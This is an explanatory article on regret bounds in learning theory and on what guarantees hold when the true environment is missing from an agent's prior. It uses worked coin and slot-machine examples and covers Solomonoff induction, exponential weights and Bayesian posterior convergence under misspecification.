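# Regret bounds and realizability: what an agent can be guaranteed when the truth may be missing from its prior

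## What is a regret bound, and what does it assume about the agent's prior?

A regret bound is a guarantee that a learning agent will do at most a certain amount worse than a stated standard of comparison. Statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists prove such bounds for agents that start out ignorant of their surroundings and must predict or act while they learn. Many of the proofs assume realizability, which means that the candidate descriptions the agent starts with include a true one. This assumption is harmless for an agent learning the bias of a coin but hard to defend for one learning about the physical world, so it matters which guarantees need it and in what form.

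### A coin and two slot machines

The *environment* is whatever produces the agent's observations, possibly in response to its actions. A *hypothesis* is a candidate description of the environment, precise enough to give a probability for the next observation. The *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses the agent considers, and the *prior* is the set of weights the agent gives them before it has observed anything.

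An agent is predicting flips of a coin whose bias it doesn't know. It considers two hypotheses, first that heads has probability 1/4 on every flip and second that it has probability 3/4, and gives each a weight of 1/2. Its probability of heads on the first flip is the weighted average, or *mixture*, which is 1/2. The coin lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The updated weights, called the *posterior*, are 1/4 for the first hypothesis and 3/4 for the second, so the mixture's probability of heads on the next flip rises to 5/8.

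*Log loss* scores a prediction by minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, in units called nats. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero, while a prediction of 1/2 has a loss of 0.693 nats whichever way the coin lands. If the second flip also lands heads, the agent's total loss over the two flips is 0.693 + 0.470 = 1.163 nats. Predicting with the hypothesis 3/4 alone would have given a loss of 0.575 nats. The difference, 0.588 nats, is the agent's *regret* relative to that hypothesis. For any sequence of heads and tails, this regret cannot exceed minus the logarithm of the hypothesis's prior weight, which here is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

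The same coin could determine what a slot machine pays. Machine B pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails, while machine A always pays 1/2. The agent plays one machine per round and sees the coin only when it plays B. If the probability of heads is 3/4, each play of A gives up 1/4 in expected reward, so an agent that plays A for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 250 relative to one that always plays B.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use machines with these payoffs to show how a simple strategy can fail to keep regret low. Suppose the agent tries each machine once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4 the first play of B pays nothing, so the agent never plays B again and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Methods that keep exploring do better. For example, the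 upper confidence bound algorithm always plays the machine with the highest average payoff that is still plausible given the data. With K machines and T rounds, its regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. As is typical of regret bounds, this total grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Even this bound assumes that each machine's payoffs come from a distribution that never changes.

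Regret is measured against a *comparator*. In the coin example the comparator was a hypothesis, and with the slot machines it was the best single machine. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory post on the theory of learning agents, uses a more demanding one, the best *policy* for the environment. A policy is a rule that picks an action from the history so far. Low regret is easy to achieve against a weak comparator. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails, and the class contains only fixed biases. The best of them is 1/2, which loses 0.693 nats on every flip. An agent that matches it has no regret, even though an agent that spotted the pattern would soon lose nothing.

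### Four assumptions that are easy to confuse

Writers use "the truth is in the prior" and similar phrases for at least four different conditions:

- The true environment is in the hypothesis class.
- The true environment has positive prior probability.
- Some hypothesis in the class has a long-run loss at least as low as every other's, whether or not it is true.
- The class contains a good policy, though perhaps no true model of the environment.

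Definitions of realizability vary, as do the terms for it. Foster and Rakhlin define it as the truth belonging to the class, and note that statisticians call this "well-specified". MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines it as the prior giving the true environment positive probability. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". A prior that gives the true environment probability zero is *misspecified*.

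Positive prior probability is the most demanding of the four, and it implies membership, but the converse can fail. If the agent spreads its prior evenly over all biases between 0 and 1, a bias of exactly 3/4 is in the class but has probability zero, as every single point does. When the true bias is 3/4, the agent's predictions still converge to it. This prior works well, yet it is misspecified under a literal reading of the definition, so for continuous families it is more sensible to require that every neighbourhood of the truth have positive probability. Theorists often avoid the issue by taking a countable class and giving every member some weight, which makes membership and positive prior probability equivalent.

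If the true distribution is among the agent's hypotheses, then one of them is best, at least under log loss, because no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the true distribution. The converse is again false. For the alternating coin, the best fixed bias is 1/2, even though that hypothesis is false. Sometimes there is no best hypothesis. If the coin produces runs of heads and tails that keep doubling in length, the biases 1/4 and 3/4 alternate forever in having the lower total log loss.

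If the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, then an optimal policy is also among the policies we get by taking the optimal policy for each hypothesis. Gene Li points out in the thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this set of policies is no larger than the set of hypotheses, and that there is no general way to convert policies back into hypotheses. This is because a false hypothesis can still yield an optimal policy. In the slot machine example, if the true bias is 0.6 and the hypotheses are 1/4 and 3/4, both hypotheses are false. But an agent that believes 3/4 will play B, which is the right choice for any bias above 1/2.

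Having a best hypothesis and having a good policy are independent of each other. If the true bias is still 0.6 and the hypotheses are 0.45 and 0.95, the first loses about 0.72 nats per flip on average and the second 1.23. An agent that watches the coin for long enough will therefore put nearly all its weight on 0.45 and prefer machine A, which is the wrong machine. The hypothesis 0.95 leads to the right policy but predicts the flips worse. If it is removed from the class, 0.45 is still the best hypothesis, but the class no longer contains a good policy. Conversely, if every hypothesis puts the chance of heads above 1/2 and B does pay more, the agent plays correctly even if no hypothesis ever emerges as the best predictor.

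### Uniform and Bayesian readings

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, distinguishes two meanings of realizability, depending on the kind of bound. A *uniform* bound holds for every environment in the class, whatever its prior weight, so the true environment only has to be in the class. A *Bayesian* bound scales with the true environment's prior probability. As she puts it, one can in effect pretend that the true environment was sampled from the prior.

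The *Bayesian regret* of a policy is the average of its regrets in the individual environments, weighted by the prior. Each of these regrets is at least zero, because it is measured against the best policy for that environment. So if the Bayesian regret is R and the true environment has prior probability p, then p times the regret in the true environment is at most R, and when p is positive that regret is at most R/p. If R is 10 units of reward and p is 1/2, the agent loses at most 20. If p is one in a million, the bound is ten million, which is uninformative over fewer than ten million rounds if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If p is 0, this argument gives no bound, because it requires dividing by p.

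If a class of environments is countable and the prior gives each one positive weight, average Bayesian regret goes to zero exactly when average regret goes to zero in each environment. The prior affects how long this may take, and for an environment with a tiny prior weight, it can take longer than any period of practical interest.

Neither kind of bound covers an environment outside the class, and a broad class does not help as much as one might hope. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which one action always has high loss, another always has low loss, and the observations do not affect the loss. The hypothesis class contains only slot-machine environments, where each observation depends only on the latest action. Consider a policy that takes the high-loss action as long as the observations strictly alternate, then switches to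 the low-loss action forever once the pattern breaks. In any slot-machine environment the pattern breaks within about two rounds on average, so the policy has very low regret across the whole class. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, it takes the high-loss action forever. The policy is contrived, as the post acknowledges, but it satisfies the regret bound, so the bound alone cannot rule it out.

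### Realizable and agnostic learning

Learning theorists call a problem *realizable* when they assume the truth is in the agent's hypothesis class. They call it *agnostic* when they don't assume this and require only that the agent do nearly as well as the best member of the class. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by acting for reward, *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) sets the goal of doing nearly as well as the best policy in a given class. It does not assume that the class contains the optimal policy, or that the learner has any class of models that captures how the environment works.

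The same regret means different things in the realizable and agnostic cases. In the realizable case, Foster and Rakhlin show that a predictor's excess log loss over the best member of the class equals its average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the truth. Low regret then means that the predictions are close to the true probabilities. In the agnostic case, it means only that the predictions are about as good as those of the best member of the class, which may be poor.

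How much an agent's guarantee weakens without the assumption that its prior contains the truth depends on the task. For prediction under log loss, it can weaken very little. With N hypotheses and T independent observations from a fixed source, averaging the mixture's successive predictors gives an expected excess loss of at most (ln N)/T, whether or not the truth is among the N hypotheses.

The gap can be large when the agent has to choose actions. *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards* (2012) studies an agent that sees some context, such as a patient's record, before choosing among K actions. For any algorithm that uses only a list of policies, the paper constructs a problem with N candidate reward functions, including the true one, on which that algorithm's regret is of order √(TK ln N), up to logarithmic factors. On the same problem, an algorithm that uses the reward functions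 themselves and discards those that fit the data badly has regret of order ln(N/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. This advantage is limited to favourable cases, because the algorithm's worst-case bound is no better than that of agnostic algorithms.

Realizability alone does not guarantee low regret when decisions have consequences over many steps, because the true model can take many attempts to find even in a small class. Foster and Rakhlin report a result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues for tasks with S possible states, two actions and H steps. There is a class of only S models, one of them true, for which every algorithm's regret over T attempts is at least of order √(min(S, 2^H)·T), capped at the maximum possible regret of T.

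### Why the truth is unlikely to be in the class

The main argument against realizability for an agent in the physical world is that the agent has limited computing power. To apply Bayes' rule, it has to work out what probability each of its hypotheses gives to each observation, so every hypothesis must be simple enough for it to run. The world contains far more than the agent can simulate, including other computers as large as itself, so none of its hypotheses, however many it has, can describe the world exactly. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the real world is more complex than any model could capture and that virtually all theoretical research on reinforcement learning had nonetheless assumed realizability. MIRI adds that the agent is itself part of the world, so an exact model would have to include the agent, which creates problems of self-reference as well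 as size.

MIRI also discusses the possibility that an agent much smaller than the world could hold the correct laws of physics and initial conditions but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. The truth would then be in its class in one sense, but the standard proofs would still not apply. They assume the agent can update by Bayes' rule, which requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to an observation. An agent that cannot compute this probability does not know how much credit to give the hypothesis.

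Pathak, replying to an exposition of infra-Bayesianism, finds it unclear when a learner's inability to represent something more complex than itself becomes an actual problem. The answer depends on which of the four assumptions a theorem uses. The complexity of the true environment is a strong reason to doubt that it is in the class, and so to doubt that it has positive prior probability. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that there is a best hypothesis or a good policy. One reason Li's thesis gives for studying agnostic learning is that in many applications the optimal policy may have a short description while the true dynamics are extremely complicated. To choose well between the two slot machines, for example, the agent only needs to learn whether the coin's bias is above or below 1/2, which it can do without modeling how coins tumble.

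## How does a hypothesis's prior probability limit prediction loss?

The total log loss of an agent that predicts with a mixture cannot be much higher than that of any hypothesis with a reasonable weight in the agent's prior. This holds for every sequence of observations, whatever produces them. For example, the coin-predicting agent's regret is at most ln 2.

### The mixture inequality

Let π(h) be the prior weight of hypothesis h. Let h(x) be the probability that h gives to a whole sequence of observations x, and let ξ(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to the same sequence. The mixture is a weighted average over every hypothesis g in the class, so

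ξ(x) = Σ π(g) g(x).

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for h alone:

ξ(x) ≥ π(h) h(x).

Taking minus the natural logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln(1/π(h)).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its observations, each conditional on the ones before, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The left side is therefore the mixture's total log loss, and −ln h(x) is the total log loss of h. So the mixture's regret relative to h is at most ln(1/π(h)) for every h and x. Sterkenburg (2026) proves the bound in the same way in *Solomonoff induction* and stresses that it does not grow with the length of the sequence.

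In the coin example, the hypothesis 3/4 gives two heads a probability of 9/16 and the hypothesis 1/4 gives them 1/16, so the mixture gives them 5/16. This is more than half of 9/16, as the inequality requires. The agent's total loss is −ln(5/16), or 1.163 nats.

If π(h) is 1/1024, the agent's regret relative to h is at most ln 1024, or 6.93 nats, however long it predicts. Over 10,000 rounds, that averages at most about 0.0007 nats per round. The agent's regret can reach this bound. Suppose it has 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights, and each predicts a different sequence of ten coin flips with certainty. The agent assigns heads a probability of 1/2 on each flip, so it loses 6.93 nats in total, while the correct hypothesis loses nothing. After the tenth flip, only the correct hypothesis has any weight left, and the agent makes the same predictions as that hypothesis from then on.

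Bayes' rule also gives an exact formula for the regret. The posterior weight of h is π(h)h(x)/ξ(x), so the regret relative to h is the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior weight to its prior weight. After two heads, the weight of the hypothesis 3/4 has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, so the regret is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.588 nats. MIRI describes the hypotheses as experts and their posterior weights as the agent's trust in them. The agent's loss exceeds an expert's only to the extent that the agent's trust in that expert has grown, and trust cannot exceed 1.

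Under log loss, the regret bound grows slowly with the size of the class. With a million equally weighted hypotheses the bound is 13.8 nats, and each doubling of the class adds 0.693 nats. In an infinite class the weights cannot all be equal. A common choice is to write each hypothesis as a computer program, in a code where no program is the beginning of another, and to give a k-bit program the weight 2^(−k). The weights then sum to at most 1, and the regret relative to a k-bit hypothesis is at most k ln 2.

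If the agent spreads its prior evenly over all biases between 0 and 1, each single bias has weight zero and the inequality gives no bound, but a similar argument does. Under this prior, every number of heads from 0 to T is equally likely in T flips, so the mixture gives the observed number a probability of 1/(T+1). A fixed bias gives it a probability of at most 1. For a given number of heads, both assign every order the same probability, so the order doesn't affect the regret. The regret relative to any bias is therefore at most ln(T+1), which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 flips. This bound grows with T, but the bound per flip goes to zero.

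All of these bounds limit how much more the agent loses than its hypotheses do. If every hypothesis is bad, the agent can match the best of them and still predict badly. With the alternating coin, an agent that considers only fixed biases loses at least 6,931 nats over 10,000 flips. If its class also contains the hypothesis of strict alternation, with a prior weight of 1/1024, it loses at most 6.93 nats.

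### What realizability adds

The mixture inequality limits only the agent's total loss, so the agent may predict much worse than h in some rounds and compensate by predicting better in others. If some hypothesis μ in the class is true and has positive weight, the agent cannot expect to predict better than μ in any round, which allows a much stronger conclusion.

When μ generates the sequence, the expected regret relative to μ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ and the mixture over the whole sequence. This divergence is at most ln(1/π(μ)), because the regret on every sequence is at most that. It is also the sum, over all rounds, of the expected divergence between the probabilities that μ and the mixture give for the next observation. Every term in this sum is at least zero, since no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the true distribution. Because the sum also stays below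 a constant, the terms must go to zero.

Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bound on the error in the agent's probabilities. For an observation with two possible values, the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the agent's probability and the true one. The expected sum of the squared errors over all rounds is therefore at most half of ln(1/π(μ)), which is 3.47 when π(μ) is 1/1024. Each round in which the agent's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 347, even if the agent predicts forever. A sum with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1, so the agent's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

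The best-known version of this result uses a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Let M(x) be the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with x when fed random bits. Predicting with M amounts to using a mixture that includes every computable distribution and gives more weight to those with short programs. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states Solomonoff's bound as follows. If a k-bit program computes the true distribution, the expected sum of squared errors is at most k ln √2 plus a constant. Since k ln √2 is half of k ln 2, this is the bound above with 2^(−k) as the prior weight. If the true distribution produces one sequence with certainty, the sum of the unsquared errors is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, because giving the actual outcome a probability of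 1 − e gives a log loss of at least e nats.

The Blackwell–Dubins merging theorem (1962) applies whenever the mixture gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ, which the mixture inequality guarantees if π(μ) is positive. Then, with μ-probability 1, the mixture's probabilities become arbitrarily close to μ's for all future events at once, not just the next observation. This includes events that depend on the whole infinite future, such as whether heads will have a long-run frequency of 3/4. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that M merges in this strong sense with every computable distribution.

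The assumption-free bound limits only the total loss relative to a hypothesis. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error in the probabilities for the next observation. Merging extends convergence to probabilities for the entire future, but the theorem doesn't give a rate. Merging can also fail where next-step prediction succeeds, for example when the agent has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and the true bias is 3/4. The agent then always assigns probability zero to the long-run frequency being exactly 3/4, although this event has probability one under the true distribution.

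Sterkenburg notes that without realizability, an agent's predictions may not converge to the truth, even on sequences that some hypothesis learns to predict. For example, suppose a coin always lands heads and the agent starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses, A and B. From the second round on, A gives heads a probability of 1 − 1/t in round t. B is certain of heads except in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it gives heads a probability of 1/2. A's predictions converge to the truth. But A and B have equal total losses after each of those special rounds, so the agent gives them equal weight again. In later special rounds, the agent's probability of heads falls to about 2/3 each time. Its regret relative to A still never exceeds ln 2, because it has less loss than A in the rounds between.

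### Losses other than log loss

Many tasks use a loss other than log loss, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The standard method for losses between 0 and 1 is *exponential weights*. The agent starts with its prior as the weights. After each round, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the learning rate η is positive, and rescales the weights to sum to one. To make a prediction, it picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights and uses that hypothesis's prediction. Its expected loss in a round is therefore the weighted average of the hypotheses' losses. Under log loss with η = 1, the multiplier is the probability the hypothesis assigned to the outcome, so the update is Bayes' rule.

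The regret bound has a similar proof. Let L(h) be the total loss of h over T rounds and A the agent's total expected loss. Let W be the sum of the weights without rescaling, so that after T rounds

W = Σ π(g) e^(−ηL(g)) ≥ π(h) e^(−ηL(h)).

In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, this factor is at most e^(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the agent's expected loss in that round. Multiplying over all rounds gives

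W ≤ e^(−ηA + η²T/8).

Combining the two inequalities, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

A − L(h) ≤ ln(1/π(h))/η + ηT/8.

This bound also requires no assumption about the truth. Its second term arises because the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average. The bound for log loss has no such term because the mixture's probability is exactly the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities.

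The bound is smallest when η is √(8 ln(1/π(h))/T), which makes the regret at most √(T ln(1/π(h))/2). For a prior weight of 1/1024 and 10,000 rounds, the best η is 0.074 and the bound is about 186, or 0.019 per round. The bound per round still goes to zero as T grows, but much more slowly than under log loss.

The bound depends strongly on η. With the same numbers, it is 1,257 for η = 1 and 6,933 for η = 0.001. A high rate makes the agent overreact to a few lucky rounds, while a low rate keeps it close to its prior for too long. The best η depends on the number of rounds, T, and on the prior weight of the hypothesis that the agent will want to have matched. The agent may know neither in advance. If it knows only T, it can set η to √(8/T), for a bound of 280 in this example. If it doesn't know T, no fixed rate is adequate, because the term ηT/8 grows in proportion to T, which keeps the bound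 on average regret above η/8.

One remedy is to restart with a smaller η each time the number of rounds doubles, which multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4. Another is to adjust η to the losses observed so far. *Low-Regret Learning* (2012), a reading list on this field, includes two papers on adaptive Hedge, which adjusts η this way.

### Competing with every computable predictor

Since these bounds don't require any hypothesis to be true, we can treat a hypothesis as a forecasting method, whether or not it describes the world. MIRI applies this reading to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed around Solomonoff's prior. AIXI's predictive loss is bounded relative to any computable predictor, even in a world that no program can reproduce. Demski and Garrabrant use this bound to answer a possible objection, that AIXI assumes the world is computable because every hypothesis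 in its prior is a program. They reply that the prior assumes only that every algorithm one might use for prediction is computable, which is far easier to accept. Their reply covers AIXI's predictions, but the known optimality results for its actions assume realizability.

Sterkenburg compares this position with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method can. A mixture over all computable predictors comes close to meeting this standard, because it has low total loss on every sequence where some computable predictor does.

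The argument's weakness is that this mixture is not itself computable. Hilary Putnam made the underlying point in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise induction. Sterkenburg's version of the proof starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least 0.693 nats in every round. But the sequence is computable, so another computable predictor gets every bit right and loses nothing. No computable predictor can therefore have bounded regret relative to all the others. If humans and machines can use only computable methods, they cannot use the mixture that competes with all of those methods.

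Solomonoff's M also has this problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes M as something a program can approximate from below but cannot compute. An agent that actually runs its hypotheses gets the same inequality, but only for the smaller set of predictors it has enough compute to run.

A bound on loss also doesn't guarantee much else that one might want from a learner. MIRI's list of what can go wrong without realizability includes posteriors that oscillate forever, poor estimates of averages and hidden variables, and failure to identify causes.

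### Rules that fix only some of the observations

People often learn a regularity without being able to predict everything around it. Suppose each even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and may follow no computable pattern. One hypothesis gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and predicts each even bit with certainty. Solomonoff's prior gives this hypothesis positive weight, so the total loss of an agent using that prior exceeds the hypothesis's total loss by at most a constant. But this bounds only the total over all bits, so the agent could do better than chance on the odd bits and lose that gain on the even bits. Under realizability, the terms for single rounds could not cancel in this way, but here the prior may contain no true hypothesis.

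Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that the agent does learn the rule, in that its probability for the correct even bit converges to 1. Their theorem covers any computable rule that either predicts the next bit from the history or abstains, provided the rule makes infinitely many predictions on the sequence, all of them correct.

The theorem applies to a normalised version of M. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that M gives to 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the remainder is in effect the probability that the sequence ends. Normalising rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 to sum to 1. For the unnormalised version, Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence of repeated bits on which the probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1. They found this surprising because Solomonoff's result holds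 with or without normalisation.

The proof by Lattimore and colleagues starts from the programs whose output breaks the rule. Cutting such a program off at its first violation turns it into a program that prints one finite string and stops. Along any infinite sequence, the combined weight of programs that print exactly the string so far and stop becomes negligible compared with the weight of programs whose output merely begins with it. For this last step, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished theorem they knew from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov report that they could not find a public version. Their own proof uses a game between two players and also gives rates. For a rule that a k-bit program can check, the sum of squared errors on the bits that the rule fixes is finite, with a bound that grows exponentially in k.

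Lattimore and colleagues had suggested a stronger result, that the sum of the errors themselves might be at most a constant times the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this is false. For one simple rule, there are arbitrarily long sequences on which the errors add up to at least the order of log N/(log log N)², where N is the sequence's length. The agent still learns the rule, but its total error on such sequences grows without bound as N increases.

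The arbitrary bits make the problem hard. In a classification task, for example, these bits are the inputs and might encode films, while the bits that the rule fixes label each film as colour or black and white. A simple program may assign the labels, but any realistic distribution over films is very complex. Bauwens and Kuznetsov compare M with a variant that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels. The inputs then add nothing to any predictor's loss, and the mixture inequality applies to the labels alone. The sum of the errors is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the length of the classifier's program.

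Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when the rule fixes only probabilities. Suppose each even bit is 1 with probability 2/3, independently of everything else, and the odd bits are again arbitrary. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* conjectures that the agent's probability of a 1 at even bits converges to 2/3, but says a proof is likely to be hard.

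*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves convergence for a modified form of Solomonoff induction. The hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what such programs will output and randomises where a definite answer would create a contradiction. The mixture of these hypotheses can be one of them, so other hypotheses can use its forecasts. One hypothesis gives 2/3 on the even bits and copies the mixture on the odd bits. Since this hypothesis and the mixture make the same forecasts on the odd bits, the agent can't offset its losses on the even bits with gains there. The mixture inequality therefore bounds the excess loss on the even bits alone, and the argument from expected loss through Pinsker's inequality works as before.

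This construction does not work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because no program can compute M's forecasts to copy them. Kusum says that the theorem does not settle the question for the ordinary predictor. Since Bauwens and Kuznetsov treat only rules that fix bits with certainty, the original question still appears to be open.

Kusum uses the same method to show that the modified predictor is calibrated on every sequence, although MIRI also lists poor calibration among the things that can go wrong without realizability. Suppose the agent keeps giving 1 a probability of 0.6, and 1 comes up in 70% of those rounds. A hypothesis that copies the agent's forecasts but replaces 0.6 with 0.7 gains an average of about 0.022 nats on the agent in each of them. If its prior weight is 1/1024, its total gain would exceed the limit of 6.93 nats after about 320 such rounds, so the agent cannot keep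 making this error.

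## Does one hypothesis end up best when none is true?

A Bayesian agent's total log loss is never much higher than that of any hypothesis with a reasonable prior weight, whether or not any of the hypotheses is true. Many arguments about learning agents also require the posterior to settle on one hypothesis eventually, or at least never to abandon a good one. A true hypothesis meets this requirement automatically. A false one usually meets it if the data are statistically stable and it has a clear advantage over its rivals, but it can fail to do so even when the agent is only predicting coin flips.

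### What it means to be best

Let L(h) be the total log loss of hypothesis h over the first T observations. Bayes' rule gives the posterior odds of h against a rival g as

(π(h)/π(g)) × e^(L(g) − L(h)).

The exponent L(g) − L(h) is the lead of h over g, in nats. There are at least three things one could mean by saying that h is best, and each is stronger than the one before:

- **Lowest average loss.** In the long run, h's loss per round is no higher than any rival's.
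- **Bounded deficit.** For each rival there is some number of nats by which h never trails it.
- **Unbounded lead.** The lead of h over each rival grows without limit.

"Best in class" usually means having the lowest average loss in the long run, but a hypothesis can meet that standard and still lose nearly all its posterior weight. Suppose hypothesis g has the lowest average loss, and the cumulative log loss of hypothesis h exceeds g's by √T nats after T rounds. The gap per round goes to zero, so h ties with g in the long run. But after 10,000 rounds the total gap is 100 nats, and the odds favoring g over h have grown by a factor of e^100. Some proofs require the agent to keep believing h, such as a proof that an agent can safely imitate a person by acting only where its leading hypotheses agree. Such proofs require at least that the total gap stay bounded.

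In a finite class, a bounded deficit keeps the posterior weight of h above some positive number, and an unbounded lead makes it converge to 1. Neither conclusion follows in an infinite class, where infinitely many rivals can together outweigh h at every moment even though each eventually falls behind.

### Why a true hypothesis never falls far behind

Suppose that a hypothesis μ in the class generates the observations, and consider the likelihood ratio g(x)/μ(x) for some rival g. Each new observation o multiplies this ratio by g(o)/μ(o), where both probabilities are conditional on the history. Under μ, the expected value of this factor is

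Σ μ(o) × g(o)/μ(o) = Σ g(o) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over the observations that μ considers possible. The ratio is therefore a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who plays games that are at best fair. By a result known as Ville's inequality, such a gambler, starting with 1 and unable to go into debt, has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. The probability that g ever leads μ by 6.93 nats is thus at most 1/1024. With probability 1 the ratio also converges to a finite limit, so μ has a bounded deficit against every rival.

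μ's lead over a rival need not grow without bound. If the rival differs from μ only on the first flip, the posterior odds between them stay fixed after that flip, so the posterior never concentrates on one of the two. This does no harm, because they make the same predictions from the second flip on.

The same reasoning limits how far the posterior weight of μ can fall. The ratio ξ(x)/μ(x), where ξ is the mixture, is a weighted average of the individual ratios, so it is also a supermartingale that starts at 1. The posterior weight of μ is π(μ) divided by this ratio, so it falls to δ only if the ratio rises to π(μ)/δ. The probability that this ever happens is at most δ/π(μ). The bound holds for infinite classes and for any dependence between observations, but it is informative only when δ is below π(μ).

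We can check the bound with a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 and an agent that gives equal prior weight to biases of 1/4 and 3/4. Each tail multiplies the odds against the truth by 3, and each head divides them by 3. The posterior weight of the truth falls to 1/82 only if tails ever lead heads by four, which has probability (1/3)^4, or 1/81. The bound is 2/82, about twice the actual probability.

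The argument assumes that μ generates the data. If the coin is fair, each flip multiplies the likelihood ratio of 1/4 to 3/4 by 3 or by 1/3 with equal probability, so the expected factor is 5/3. The inverse ratio has the same expected factor. Neither ratio is a supermartingale, and either hypothesis can fall arbitrarily far behind the other.

### When the posterior settles on a false hypothesis

With finitely many hypotheses and independent observations from a fixed source, the average loss of each hypothesis converges to its expected loss by the law of large numbers. That expected loss is a constant plus the hypothesis's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source. If one hypothesis has a strictly lower divergence than the rest, its lead over each of them grows in proportion to T. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the agent considers only the probabilities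 1/4 and 3/4. After 100 flips, heads typically lead tails by about 20, so the odds for 3/4 are about 3^20, or 3.5 billion to one, and the agent is nearly certain of a hypothesis that is false but closer to the truth than the other.

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent data, this set consists of the hypotheses closest to the source in divergence. It can contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior does not converge. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions for convergence to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true. Exponential models, which include coin biases and normal distributions, are well behaved under mild assumptions.

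Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. The speed of concentration depends on how much prior weight lies near the best hypotheses and on the entropy of the class, which measures how many distinguishable hypotheses it contains.

All of this work assumes that the observations are independent. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, dropped that assumption as well. He works with the *divergence rate* of a hypothesis, its long-run excess loss per observation over the true distribution. His main conditions are roughly as follows:

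- The average excess loss of each hypothesis actually converges to its divergence rate.
- Some of the prior weight is on hypotheses whose rate is finite.
- There is a growing set of well-behaved hypotheses on which these averages converge uniformly. The prior weight outside this set shrinks exponentially with time, at a rate more than twice the lowest divergence rate in the class.
- The averages on the set have nearly converged by the time the set comes into use.
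- The set eventually includes near-best members of every group of hypotheses with positive prior weight.

Any group of hypotheses whose divergence rates all exceed the lowest by some fixed margin then loses all its posterior weight. In a finite class, the last three conditions follow from the first two. In an infinite class they are hard to check, and Shalizi calls the fourth "frankly annoying". The third has another problem, because how quickly the prior weight must shrink depends on how wrong the best hypotheses are, which the agent doesn't know. Shalizi concludes that conditions on the prior alone do not seem enough to guarantee convergence when the class is misspecified, at least with his methods.

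In *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) proved a bound on the posterior that assumes nothing about the source. Their agent treats the observations as independent draws from an unknown distribution over finitely many outcomes, and its prior gives at least some minimum weight to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis it considers. A hypothesis is a near-minimiser if its average loss on the data so far is within ε of the lowest in the class. After T observations, the odds in favour of the near-minimisers are at least a constant times e^(αεT) on every possible sequence of data, for any α below 1. If the data are in fact independent draws from a fixed source, this also gives a rate for Berk's theorem. Except with exponentially small probability, the posterior weight away from the closest hypotheses is exponentially small.

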